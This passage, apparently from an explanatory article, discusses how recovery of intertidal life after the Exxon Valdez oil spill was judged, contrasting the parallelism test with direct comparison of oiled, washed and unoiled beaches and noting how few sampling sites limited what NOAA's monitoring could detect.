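| 1994 | 80 | 40 | 50% |

From 1992, both populations change by the same percentage each year, so the washed beach passes the test, although it would fail a direct comparison every year. Peterson and colleagues had proposed a direct comparison, but Skalski and colleagues advise against relying on such comparisons after an accidental spill.

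On the beaches NOAA monitored, populations rebounded over one to two years, starting around 1990. They grew elevenfold on washed beaches and threefold on oiled beaches that were not harshly cleaned. If they returned to the level they would have had without the spill, they had fallen to about 9% of that level on the washed beaches and 33% on the others. But the rebound happened at about the same time on both kinds of beach, and by 1992 or 1993 most populations were changing in parallel with those on unoiled beaches. Skalski and colleagues found no measurable delay from the washing.

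This seems to contradict the 1996 report, but much of the disagreement comes from the two definitions of recovery. A washed beach with half as many clams as an unoiled one can still pass the parallelism test. That result is right if the beach always had half as many. But if the washing removed sediment that clams need, the beach is still damaged and the test can't detect it.

The test can also miss a difference because researchers sampled too few beaches. Skalski and colleagues calculated that two affected and two unaffected sites were enough to detect a rebound in rockweed as large as the one on washed beaches. For animals living in the sediment, even a 70% chance of detecting such a rebound would take at least six of each. NOAA did most of its sediment sampling low on the shore, where it had sampled no more than four washed stations up to 1994. Fukuyama, Shigenaka and Coats (2014), in *Status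 of intertidal infaunal communities following the Exxon Valdez oil spill*, found that most affected groups of these animals had a burst of new arrivals one to two years after the spill. That is good evidence that recovery had begun, but with so few sites, later parallel change is weaker evidence that recovery was complete.

When NOAA's monitoring ended in 2000, some oiled beaches still had fewer animals and a different mix of species in their sediment. The sediment's grain size also differed, which NOAA says may have resulted from the aggressive cleaning.
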